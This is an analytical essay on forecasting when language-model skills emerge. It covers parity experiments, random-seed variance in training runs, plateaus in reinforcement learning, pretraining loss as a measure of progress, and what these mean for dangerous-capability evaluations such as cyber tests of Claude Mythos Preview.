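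Worked solutions may also be present in the training data but outnumbered by bare answers. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the parity of 50 bits. Some training examples showed the parity so far after each bit, while the rest gave only the answer. When a quarter of the examples included the steps, the models learned to write correct solutions, but they did so only about a quarter of the time and otherwise gave a bare answer that was no better than a guess. Their sampled answers were therefore right 62.5% of the time. But when the researchers always took the most likely next token, accuracy stayed near 50% even after millions of training examples.

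This default answer improved only when more than about a third of the examples showed the steps. The threshold comes from the second token, where the text either continues or stops. A long solution always starts by copying the first bit, and a bare answer matches that bit half the time. If a share p of the examples are long, then a share p start with the first bit and continue, while a share (1 − p)/2 start with it and stop. Continuing is the more likely choice only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, which means p must be above 1/3.

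A developer who tested only the default answer would have seen no skill. The loss on the written steps would have shown it clearly, and so would a few sampled solutions. When worked solutions are rare, a skill can be missing from a test score but easy to see in the task loss, if developers measure that loss on examples that include the steps.

Training on many correct solutions is also not always enough to learn a skill. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers training data from two sources that always agree on the final answer but reach it by different steps. Solutions from either source alone are easy to learn from. But if each source covers different questions, and no efficient method can predict which source covers a new question, learning to give the right answer can be infeasible. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on an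 adversary who chooses how to divide the questions, so ordinary web text is probably much easier to learn from. Even in the hard case, a learner that knows which source wrote each training solution can learn both styles and offer two answers to each new question. One of them will usually be right, so anyone who looked at both would see much of the skill.

Perhaps the most worrying possibility is a skill with several rare parts that are useful only together. If the parts have other uses, the model will learn them from other text, but it still has to discover which ones to combine. Suppose a model has 10,000 internal features and a new skill needs three of them, with no benefit from any two. There are about 167 billion possible sets of three, compared with 50 million pairs if the skill needs only two. The staircase theorem gives a more optimistic result for targets such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄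 + x₁x₂x₃x₄, but there the separate bits help to predict the same label as their product, which guides the network towards combining them. Features learned for unrelated purposes don't provide that guidance.

Experiments on ordinary text could in principle show how common such skills are, but it is hard to separate the possible causes of a failure. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* describes the problem for parity. If a model does badly on parity after seeing few parity strings, the cause could be the shortage of examples, an accompanying change in the typical length of the training strings, or the difficulty of parity for that kind of network. In natural text, it is also unclear where one task ends and another begins.

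### A worked case: naming the day of the week

Working out which weekday a date falls on is a harmless skill with several steps. One method assigns numbers to the day of the month, the month and the year, adds them, and takes the remainder after division by 7, which gives the weekday. January and February need a correction in leap years. A parity is the same kind of sum with division by 2, so this skill ought to be a good candidate for a flat loss.

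Suppose first that every date in the training text stands alone, and that the years are spread evenly over the calendar's 28-year cycle. The table gives the best score that a model could reach with only some of the parts:

| What the model has learned | Weekday right | Loss on the weekday (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or any one part | 14% | 1.95 |
| Day and month | 14% | 1.95 |
| Month and year | 16% | 1.94 |
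| Day and year | 25% | 1.86 |
| All three | 100% | 0 |

Learning any one part alone gains the model essentially nothing. A model that knows only the day and the month is still guessing, because the unknown year makes all seven weekdays equally likely. Knowing the day and the year helps a little, since the months don't spread evenly over the seven possible remainders. With dates like these, the task loss would stay almost flat until the model had learned all three parts, and then fall by nearly 2 nats.

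Weekdays are much easier to learn from real dates because some years appear far more often than others, which makes the month and day useful even without the year. If a fifth of all dates come from one year, a model that uses only the month and day can treat every date as if it came from that year. It then gets 31% of weekdays right, with a loss of 1.85.

Dates also tend to appear near other dates. After "Monday 3 March", a diary continues with "Tuesday 4 March", and a model needs only the order of the weekdays to predict this. To predict the weekday of 14 March from that of 3 March, it needs to count in sevens. Crossing into April requires the length of March, and moving to the same date a year later usually means moving forward one weekday, because 365 days is 52 weeks and one day. The earlier date supplies the rest of the sum, so learning each new part lowers the loss by itself. Some websites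 also explain the whole method with worked examples, where a model can lower its loss by predicting the number for March even if it cannot yet finish the sum.

This skill may therefore seem to appear suddenly or gradually, depending on which examples the developer measures. The task loss should fall in stages when measured on weekdays mentioned in diaries and news reports. If the examples are isolated dates from scattered years, the loss could stay near 1.95 while the model learned almost everything it needed. Neither pattern would be visible in the aggregate loss, because weekdays make up so few of the tokens in ordinary text.

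A dangerous skill could stay hidden for longer if text about it lacked these aids. Skills that specialists practise but seldom explain in writing come closest to this, because there may be few beginners' versions or complete solutions. Even then, some parts of the skill would probably have everyday uses, as the lengths of the months do, and the flat stretch would last only as long as the model needed to combine them.

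### Skills that look random to every efficient test

Cryptography is the extreme case. Under standard assumptions, a short secret key can define a rule that assigns each input a yes or a no, and nobody without the key can tell the answers from coin flips in any feasible amount of time. Wies and colleagues use this to show that some tasks are impossible for any efficient learner that sees only questions and answers. On such a task, the loss would stay at 0.69 nats, the level of random guessing, however long training lasted.

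Training a network is also a feasible computation, so it cannot find such a rule from examples alone. If the text spelled out the steps, the network could learn the rule, but the loss on those steps would fall as it learned. Skills that people acquire from practice and teaching are also unlikely to look random to every efficient learner, since people learn them with limited time and few examples.

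There is a more general reason to doubt that ordinary training produces skills that are invisible in this strongest sense. If training would reach a skill from some checkpoint in a feasible amount of time, a developer can copy the checkpoint, continue training the copy, and see whether the skill appears. This is a poor warning system, because it may take as much compute as the rest of the run and it creates the skill that the developer is worried about. For some skills, there might be no test that takes much less compute, but nobody has shown this for a skill that people actually use. Someone who knew the key to a cryptographic rule could deliberately write the rule into a network's weights, but that would be sabotage rather than a result of ordinary training.

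## Does a skill arrive at the same point in every training run?

Du and colleagues found that test scores followed a single curve as loss fell, but each of their 28 smaller models had a different combination of size and amount of training. To measure how much the timing of a skill depends on luck, researchers have to repeat the same run with different random seeds. If those runs differ in skill at the same loss, the aggregate loss can't determine when a skill will appear.

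### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seeds, until the models stopped improving on the training lengths. At many sizes the test scores fell into two groups, with some models handling the longer numbers well and others mostly failing.

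As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose more gradually, so size mainly changed the odds of success. Successful runs did appear suddenly when the models went from two layers to three, but most runs didn't succeed until the models were considerably larger. All-or-nothing marking does not explain the two groups of runs, because they remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer.

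In a second experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. The loss on these examples therefore couldn't show which rule a model had learned. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, models with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. In this case, the larger models applied a rule more consistently, but individual runs had more extreme scores.

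The third experiment came closer to a real language model. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further in 80 separate runs. The training text was 10% exam questions from MMLU and 90% news. One group of runs ended up scoring near 0% on MMLU, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, but their losses on MMLU questions formed separate groups.

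This is direct evidence that the aggregate loss can fail to reflect a difference in skill, though the skill was modest. The low-scoring runs had mostly failed to relearn how to answer in the multiple-choice format. All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained model, so they are weaker evidence than the addition models of how chance affects a complete training run. A version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same mix of text, did at least as well as guessing every time.

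### How changing odds can look like a jump

Suppose that a developer trains ten models of each size, and that a model scores 90% if it learns a skill and 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are invented:

| Parameters | Successful runs out of ten | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 30 million | 1 | 14% | 5% |
| 100 million | 4 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 million | 8 | 73% | 90% |
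| 1 billion | 10 | 90% | 90% |

The odds improve steadily, but the median jumps between 100 and 300 million parameters. The average is smoother, although no model scores 39%. If the developer had trained only the 30-million and 300-million models, the average would also seem to jump, from 14% to 73%.

Most studies train one model of each size. Picking one run at random from each row gives a single jump from 5% to 90% in 86% of cases. The jump comes at 300 million parameters in 43% of cases, at 100 million in 29%, at 1 billion in 11% and at 30 million in 3%. In the remaining 14%, the skill appears, is missing from a larger model, and then returns. A developer might mistake this chance variation for a problem with the larger model.

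Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in a counting task. They could produce either a sharp jump or a nearly straight line by choosing which seed to use. Over some size ranges, even the average score across all runs fell as the models got wider, though the average among successful runs did not.

### When the Pythia models learn

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, but chance also affects when a skill arrives during training. Baherwani and colleagues found that the time varied with the random seed in Pythia models, though larger models learned earlier on average. They studied five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. For each skill, they chose one prompt and found the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was the correct one.

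One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9, then started again and stopped at 8. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million eventually predicted the 9, but at very different points in training. Another prompt described two people, and the model had to work out which of them was receiving something. At around 124 million parameters, most runs never learned to do this.

The jumps in the probability of the right token may be less sudden than they look. For most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a rise that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Different prompts for the same skill also became solvable at different times in the same run. A single prompt therefore gives a precise date for when the model could solve that prompt, but not for when it learned the skill as a whole.

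To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one before it. They gave the prompt to the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replaced only one head's pattern with the recorded one. They repeated this for every head and selected the 16 whose replacement raised the probability of the right token most. Replacing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints.

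The earlier checkpoint could therefore do most of the computation the skill requires once it attended to the right tokens. This is good evidence that it mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But the method can't serve as a warning, because it needs a checkpoint that already has the skill.

### Parity inside an attention task

Baherwani and colleagues then built a task in which they knew the right attention pattern. Each example consists of 16 random bits followed by 16 more, and each of the later bits is the parity of three of the earlier ones. They call this a linear map because one matrix of 0s and 1s, with arithmetic modulo 2, describes the rule. The task amounts to 16 sparse parity problems, each with 560 possible sets of three bits.

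A one-layer transformer solved these problems abruptly and at different times. Solving each one lowered the loss on one output bit by up to 0.69 nats, or the average over all 16 bits by about 0.04 nats, so the total loss alternated between plateaus and drops. With other random seeds, the model solved the problems in a different order.

With 32 bits, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one earlier bit or on all 32. There are 32 ways to choose one bit and one way to choose all 32, but about 601 million ways to choose 16. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the right bits, the 16-bit task became easy and the plateaus disappeared.

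Learning where to attend can therefore be as hard as sparse parity. The Pythia skills may be easier to learn, since a model trained on ordinary text can lower its loss by attending to only some of the right tokens. Adding attention heads also helped models learn the linear map, even when each head was very small. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would help explain why larger models tend to learn sooner.

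### Similar averages, different answers

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from what are apparently the same 50 runs. Average scores on standard tests followed similar paths across seeds, with improvement starting at around step 1,000. Measurements of how much grammatical and other linguistic information the models' internal states contained also changed at similar times. Only two runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters, and both had visible spikes in their loss.

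The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For most of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, two models gave the same answer to about 62% of questions.

Both results can be true because an average over many prompts hides differences in timing. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and each run learns each prompt at a random moment during training. Halfway through, nearly every run would score between 47% and 53%, but any two runs would differ on about half the prompts. The test score would look highly predictable even if nobody could predict when a run would solve a particular prompt.

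In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found a similar pattern in next-token predictions. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, Pythia models with different seeds became less alike while their loss kept falling. Later, the larger models slowly grew more similar again, but the smallest did not. The disagreement was greatest on rare tokens, where the models ended training less alike than they had started. A skill needed to predict only a few tokens may therefore be especially sensitive to the seed.

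Very common skills can arrive on a regular schedule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predicted when the heads that continue repeated text would form:

U = 573,800 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps, B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens. For passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps with 16 passages per batch and about 780 with 512. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and three seeds gave similar results. In Howe's 30 copying runs, the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest.

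Finishing the repeated count from 1 to 9 is also a form of copying, yet the Pythia models learned to do it at scattered times. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that one part of a model may carry out the copying while another controls when it happens. If so, even when the copying mechanism forms at a regular time, some tasks that depend on it may not be learned at a regular time.

### Gradual parts beneath a sudden drop

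A skill that appears suddenly can also have parts that develop gradually. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* traces the sudden drop in loss in its small transformers to three such parts. One records the previous token, one finds the matching item in the context, and one copies that item's label to the output. The researchers separated them by clamping, which means holding some of the network's internal signals at the values they should have after training while the rest of the network learns. When they clamped two parts, the loss fell in a nearly smooth curve as the third developed.

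The parts learn slowly together for the same reason as the weights in the simplified parity network, where each weight's growth depended on the product of the others. In a toy version, let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Training then increases a at the rate

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three strengths are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, which is 90 times faster.

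This helps explain both the drop and its timing. The matching part took longer to learn when the data contained more kinds of items, and the copying part took longer when there were more labels. Either change delayed the drop. Chance also affected the timing. The researchers trained the network from the same starting weights with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Each head could learn the task alone, but at a different time. The network learned faster with all eight active than with any one alone.

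The gradual parts give limited warning, though, because their smooth curves come from training in which the researchers had already supplied the other two parts.

### Evidence from larger models

The clearest evidence that a skill can appear at different points in different training runs comes from small models and simple skills. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models and more sophisticated skills might behave differently.

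Repeated runs of larger models have mostly produced similar average scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, though scores on BLiMP, the grammar test, varied by 1.6 points. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found differences of 2 to 4 points on many tests, although the loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. None of these models did better than guessing on simple questions that required combining two facts, so the comparison is weak evidence about harder reasoning.

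Allen-Zhu also describes a case in which luck matters more. If the training data contain one-step and three-step problems but no two-step ones, a model may or may not learn to solve the three-step problems after long training. This fits the theory of staircases.

The largest set of repeated runs is in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), who trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. The average score was 70.1% on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, and 4.1% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Neither test showed any sign of some runs succeeding while others failed.

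On MMLU, however, all ten models still scored close to chance. When Madaan and colleagues trained one model with 13 billion parameters for longer, its MMLU score and the probability it gave to the right answers both jumped at about 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller models had stopped at about a quarter of that, so we can't tell from them whether the jump would have come at the same point in each.

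### Forecasting odds instead of a date

If chance decides which runs learn a skill, a useful forecast gives the probability that a model of a certain size will have the skill by the end of training. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should predict both this probability and the score of a successful run. One simple approach is to train many small models and fit the share p that succeed to a curve such as

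ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln N

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are fitted constants. In the invented example, one success in ten at 30 million parameters and four in ten at 100 million give a forecast of 77% at 300 million, close to the eight in ten in the table.

However, ten runs per size are too few for much confidence. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. Ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%, and ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Developers can afford that many runs only for very small models, and the odds may change with size differently in larger models.

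Even if we knew that a run had a 40% chance of producing a skill, we could not tell from its size or aggregate loss whether it would. Measurements during the run might help, but in the Pythia models, van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final performance from statistics of its weights only after at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

Larger models tend to learn a given skill more reliably, but they may still be unreliable at learning skills that are new at their size. The first model to gain a dangerous skill may well do so while the odds are still low. If ten developers each trained a model with an independent 10% chance of learning such a skill, there would be a 65% chance that at least one model learned it, even though each developer could correctly have forecast that its own model probably would not.

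## Skills that come from training after pretraining

Most of the forecasts described so far stop at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, mainly with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. The finished model can also reason at length in writing before it answers and use tools, such as a program that runs code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay published by Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on RL. A skill could therefore go from absent to strong after pretraining without any change in pretraining loss.

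### The long wait for success

In the simplest form of RL, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that a single adjustable score θ sets the probability p that the model succeeds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The average reward is p, so training raises θ at a rate equal to the slope of p, which is p(1 − p). Each change in θ then changes p by the same slope again. Multiplying the two gives

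dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time. Growth is slow at first for two reasons. The model rarely succeeds, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from, and a small rise in the score barely changes a probability close to zero. Integrating gives the time needed to go from one success rate to another, which is the change in

2 ln(p / (1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p

Starting from p = 0.0001, this gives:

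| Success rate | Time units |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.02% | 5,001 |
| 0.1% | 9,005 |
| 1% | 9,909 |
| 10% | 10,004 |
| 50% | 10,017 |
| 90% | 10,031 |

It takes about 10,000 time units to reach 10% and only about 13 more to reach 50%.

The plateau comes from the pass/fail reward. If the training data contained the right answer and the model learned by lowering −ln p, as in pretraining, p would grow at the rate p(1 − p)² and reach 10% after about 7 time units. The reward also carries very little information. AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts an upper limit of about 16 bits on what a model can learn from one token of text. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. When the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the average is about 0.0015 bits per attempt.

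This progress is invisible only in the weakest of the four senses, where the test score is flat but the probability p of a right answer is rising. Anyone who measures p finely enough can follow it. The average number of attempts per success, 1/p, falls by almost exactly one per time unit for most of the plateau, so a developer who plotted it would see a nearly straight line heading toward the jump. The difficulty is that measuring p takes many samples. In 100,000 attempts, the model would succeed about 10 times at the start of the plateau and 20 times halfway through, which is barely enough to tell the two apart.

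A similar limit applies to a real network with billions of weights. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that if one outcome has probability p_o, the gradient of the average reward has length at most G(1 − p_o), where G limits how strongly the weights affect each outcome's log-probability. If the likely outcome is failure, 1 − p_o is the success rate p. With plain gradient training on one task, p can then grow no faster than G²p², so it again takes a long time to rise if it starts near zero.

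Real training also has to estimate the gradient from small groups of attempts. A common method compares the attempts in a group with each other, so it learns nothing if all of them get the same reward. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the chance that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures as

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With eight attempts per group, over 99% of groups are useful when p is one half, but only one in 1,250 is useful when p is 0.0001.

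*What Broke & Why* (2026), which draws practical lessons from RL runs, describes the result on maths problems. The model solved the easy problems on every attempt and the hard ones on none, and in the hardest run 70% of the training steps had a gradient of zero. On a plot of the reward, this looks the same as a model that has reached its limit, but a developer can tell the two apart by counting the groups in which every attempt got the same reward. The paper recommends partial credit, which scores a nearly right answer above a poor one and so gives the model the same kind of help as a staircase structure.

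### How pretraining sets the length of the wait

In the equation, the wait lasts about 1/p₀ time units, where p₀ is the success rate when RL begins. That rate comes from pretraining and is very sensitive to the loss. In the all-or-nothing tasks discussed earlier, lowering the loss by 0.02 nats per token makes a perfect 200-token answer about 55 times as likely.

Suppose one model starts RL with a success probability p₀ of 0.00001. Its successor's loss is 0.02 nats per token lower on the solution, so it starts at about 0.00055. The first model needs about 100,000 time units to learn the skill and the second about 1,800. If developers train both for 10,000 units, the first will still succeed once in 90,000 attempts, and the second will succeed almost every time.

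So a small, smooth improvement in pretraining can become a jump after RL. This is a toy calculation, and real models also learn from easier problems in the meantime, which could shorten the wait a lot. Still, the calculation suggests that developers should sample from the pretrained model before RL begins. In 100,000 attempts, the first model would succeed about once and the second about 55 times.

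### New skills or better use of old ones

Sampling the pretrained model gives warning of a skill only if the model already has that skill to some degree. Enough attempts will reveal skills that RL merely makes more reliable, but every attempt may fail at a new skill that RL builds.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the first possibility. It compares pretrained models with their RL-trained versions on maths problems, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better when k was small, but the pretrained models overtook them when k was in the tens or hundreds.

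For example, suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. After RL, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model solves 60% of the problems and the pretrained model solves 2%. With 200 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solves 98%, while the RL-trained model still solves 60%.

However, a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that RL does promote correct reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, from theory and experiments, that a model can improve at sub-tasks it can already solve and combine them into lines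 of reasoning that the pretrained model lacked.

I think this last argument makes the dispute partly one about words.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the task 90% of the time. The risk has changed, whether or not that counts as a new skill. With thirty steps, the pretrained model would succeed about once in a billion attempts and the trained one 74% of the time. No practical amount of sampling on the whole task would have given a warning, but testing the steps separately would have.

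The question was still open in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Pretrained models already backtrack and check their work, and earlier research cited in the paper found that starting an answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the Qwen3 model, recovers much of the gain from RL. The paper's own experiments intervene on a pretrained model while it works on hard competition problems, and the subtitle describes RL's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". If so little can bring out a skill, a developer who tests the pretrained model with an ordinary prompt may badly underestimate what it can do. Most of this evidence comes from maths, though, where a program can check the answers, and it may not carry over to long tasks with tools.

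### Forecasting the gains from RL

RL has its own scaling laws, which predict a success rate directly instead of a loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate R as RL compute C grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If R₀ is 20%, A is 80%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU hours, the formula gives 50% after 10,000 hours, 60% after 20,000 and 68% after 40,000.

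Most of the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours because the curve is more stable without them. That is reasonable for planning a run, but a developer looking for early warning cares most about this slow beginning. While compute C is far below the midpoint C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, where A is the ceiling and R₀ is the starting score. A high ceiling with a distant midpoint then fits the early results as well as a low ceiling with a near one, so a developer can't tell from them how far the skill will rise.

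*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this curve and a simpler one in which the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed runs very well. In maths, their forecasts were highly reliable up to about twice the compute of those runs, but they varied more in coding and planning, where training is noisier. Twice the compute is a short range for a forecast, and coding is closer than maths to the skills that worry safety researchers.

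### Equal loss, unequal skill

Kaplan wrote his essay in reply to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should share their pretraining losses and use them as a common measure of progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that methods other than pretraining mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on text from the company's own codebase, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's losses.

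Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
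| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because they use different data and units. Davidmanheim (2026) adds, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each token. Losses can still be compared within each company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points above GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss.

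Pretraining loss didn't capture these gains because the models made them after pretraining. On sparse parity, by contrast, a model makes progress during training that its loss doesn't show. These figures show no such hidden progress during pretraining.

Capabilities have also improved over time with little change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group, found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

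In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. The capability index has not sped up as much, according to 机器之心's summary of their analysis. A curve fitted to predict skill from loss in one period would therefore have given poor forecasts in the other. Some of the faster fall in loss could be an artefact, since OpenAI's test text is small and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

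The toy calculation gives Pachocki's view some support. In it, pretraining determined whether RL got started at all, so a lower loss could matter a great deal even if the gain appears only later. He expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. The company's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732.

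In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Ruling out a dangerous skill requires an upper bound. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also show that a high loss doesn't rule out strong capabilities, since a model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

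### Compute as the wrong input

Forecasters outside the companies usually don't know a model's loss, so they start from an estimate of its training compute. In his essay, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's capabilities than its pretraining loss. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it.

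In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure for each model includes RL. A commenter on the post points out that "most" does not rule out the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

Better algorithms change the constants in the scaling law. If they make each operation ten times as effective, a run with 10²⁶ operations reaches the loss that the old formula predicts for 10²⁷. Outsiders had also overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Overestimating compute makes the predicted loss too low, while using the old formula makes it too high, so someone who made both errors could still have predicted the right loss. A developer who measured the loss would have seen the benefit of better pretraining algorithms at once, so none of this is evidence of a jump in capabilities that didn't show up in the loss.

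### Was Claude Mythos a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview is a more direct test because it involves a dangerous skill, exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

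At first, many people thought Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Both scored close to the maximum on several older tests, and some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. We would expect this pattern if the model had become somewhat more reliable at each step. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. But with only ten attempts each, the earlier models may have been closer to Mythos Preview than these results suggest.

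It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software library, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

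The seven months measure a departure from a trend over time and don't directly measure loss. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, so the second drop was almost as large as the first. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos fits the earlier trend once you allow for its larger size and the time that had passed. On this evidence, the forecast should not have been based on the date.

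That doesn't prove that a forecast from the loss would have done better. The models' ability to exploit flaws could still have improved faster than one would predict from the loss, especially if much of the gain came from RL. To find out, someone would have to plot successive Claude models' scores on the same exploitation tests against their losses, both before and after RL.

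## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm or could cause it by itself. Developers use the results to decide whether to continue training the model, which safeguards it needs and whether to release it. These decisions remain in effect for weeks or months, but a test shows only what the model could do when it was tested. If a skill can appear without warning, a reassuring result may be out of date before the next test.

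### How the tests work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. It defines two levels of capability in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can, for example, carry out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

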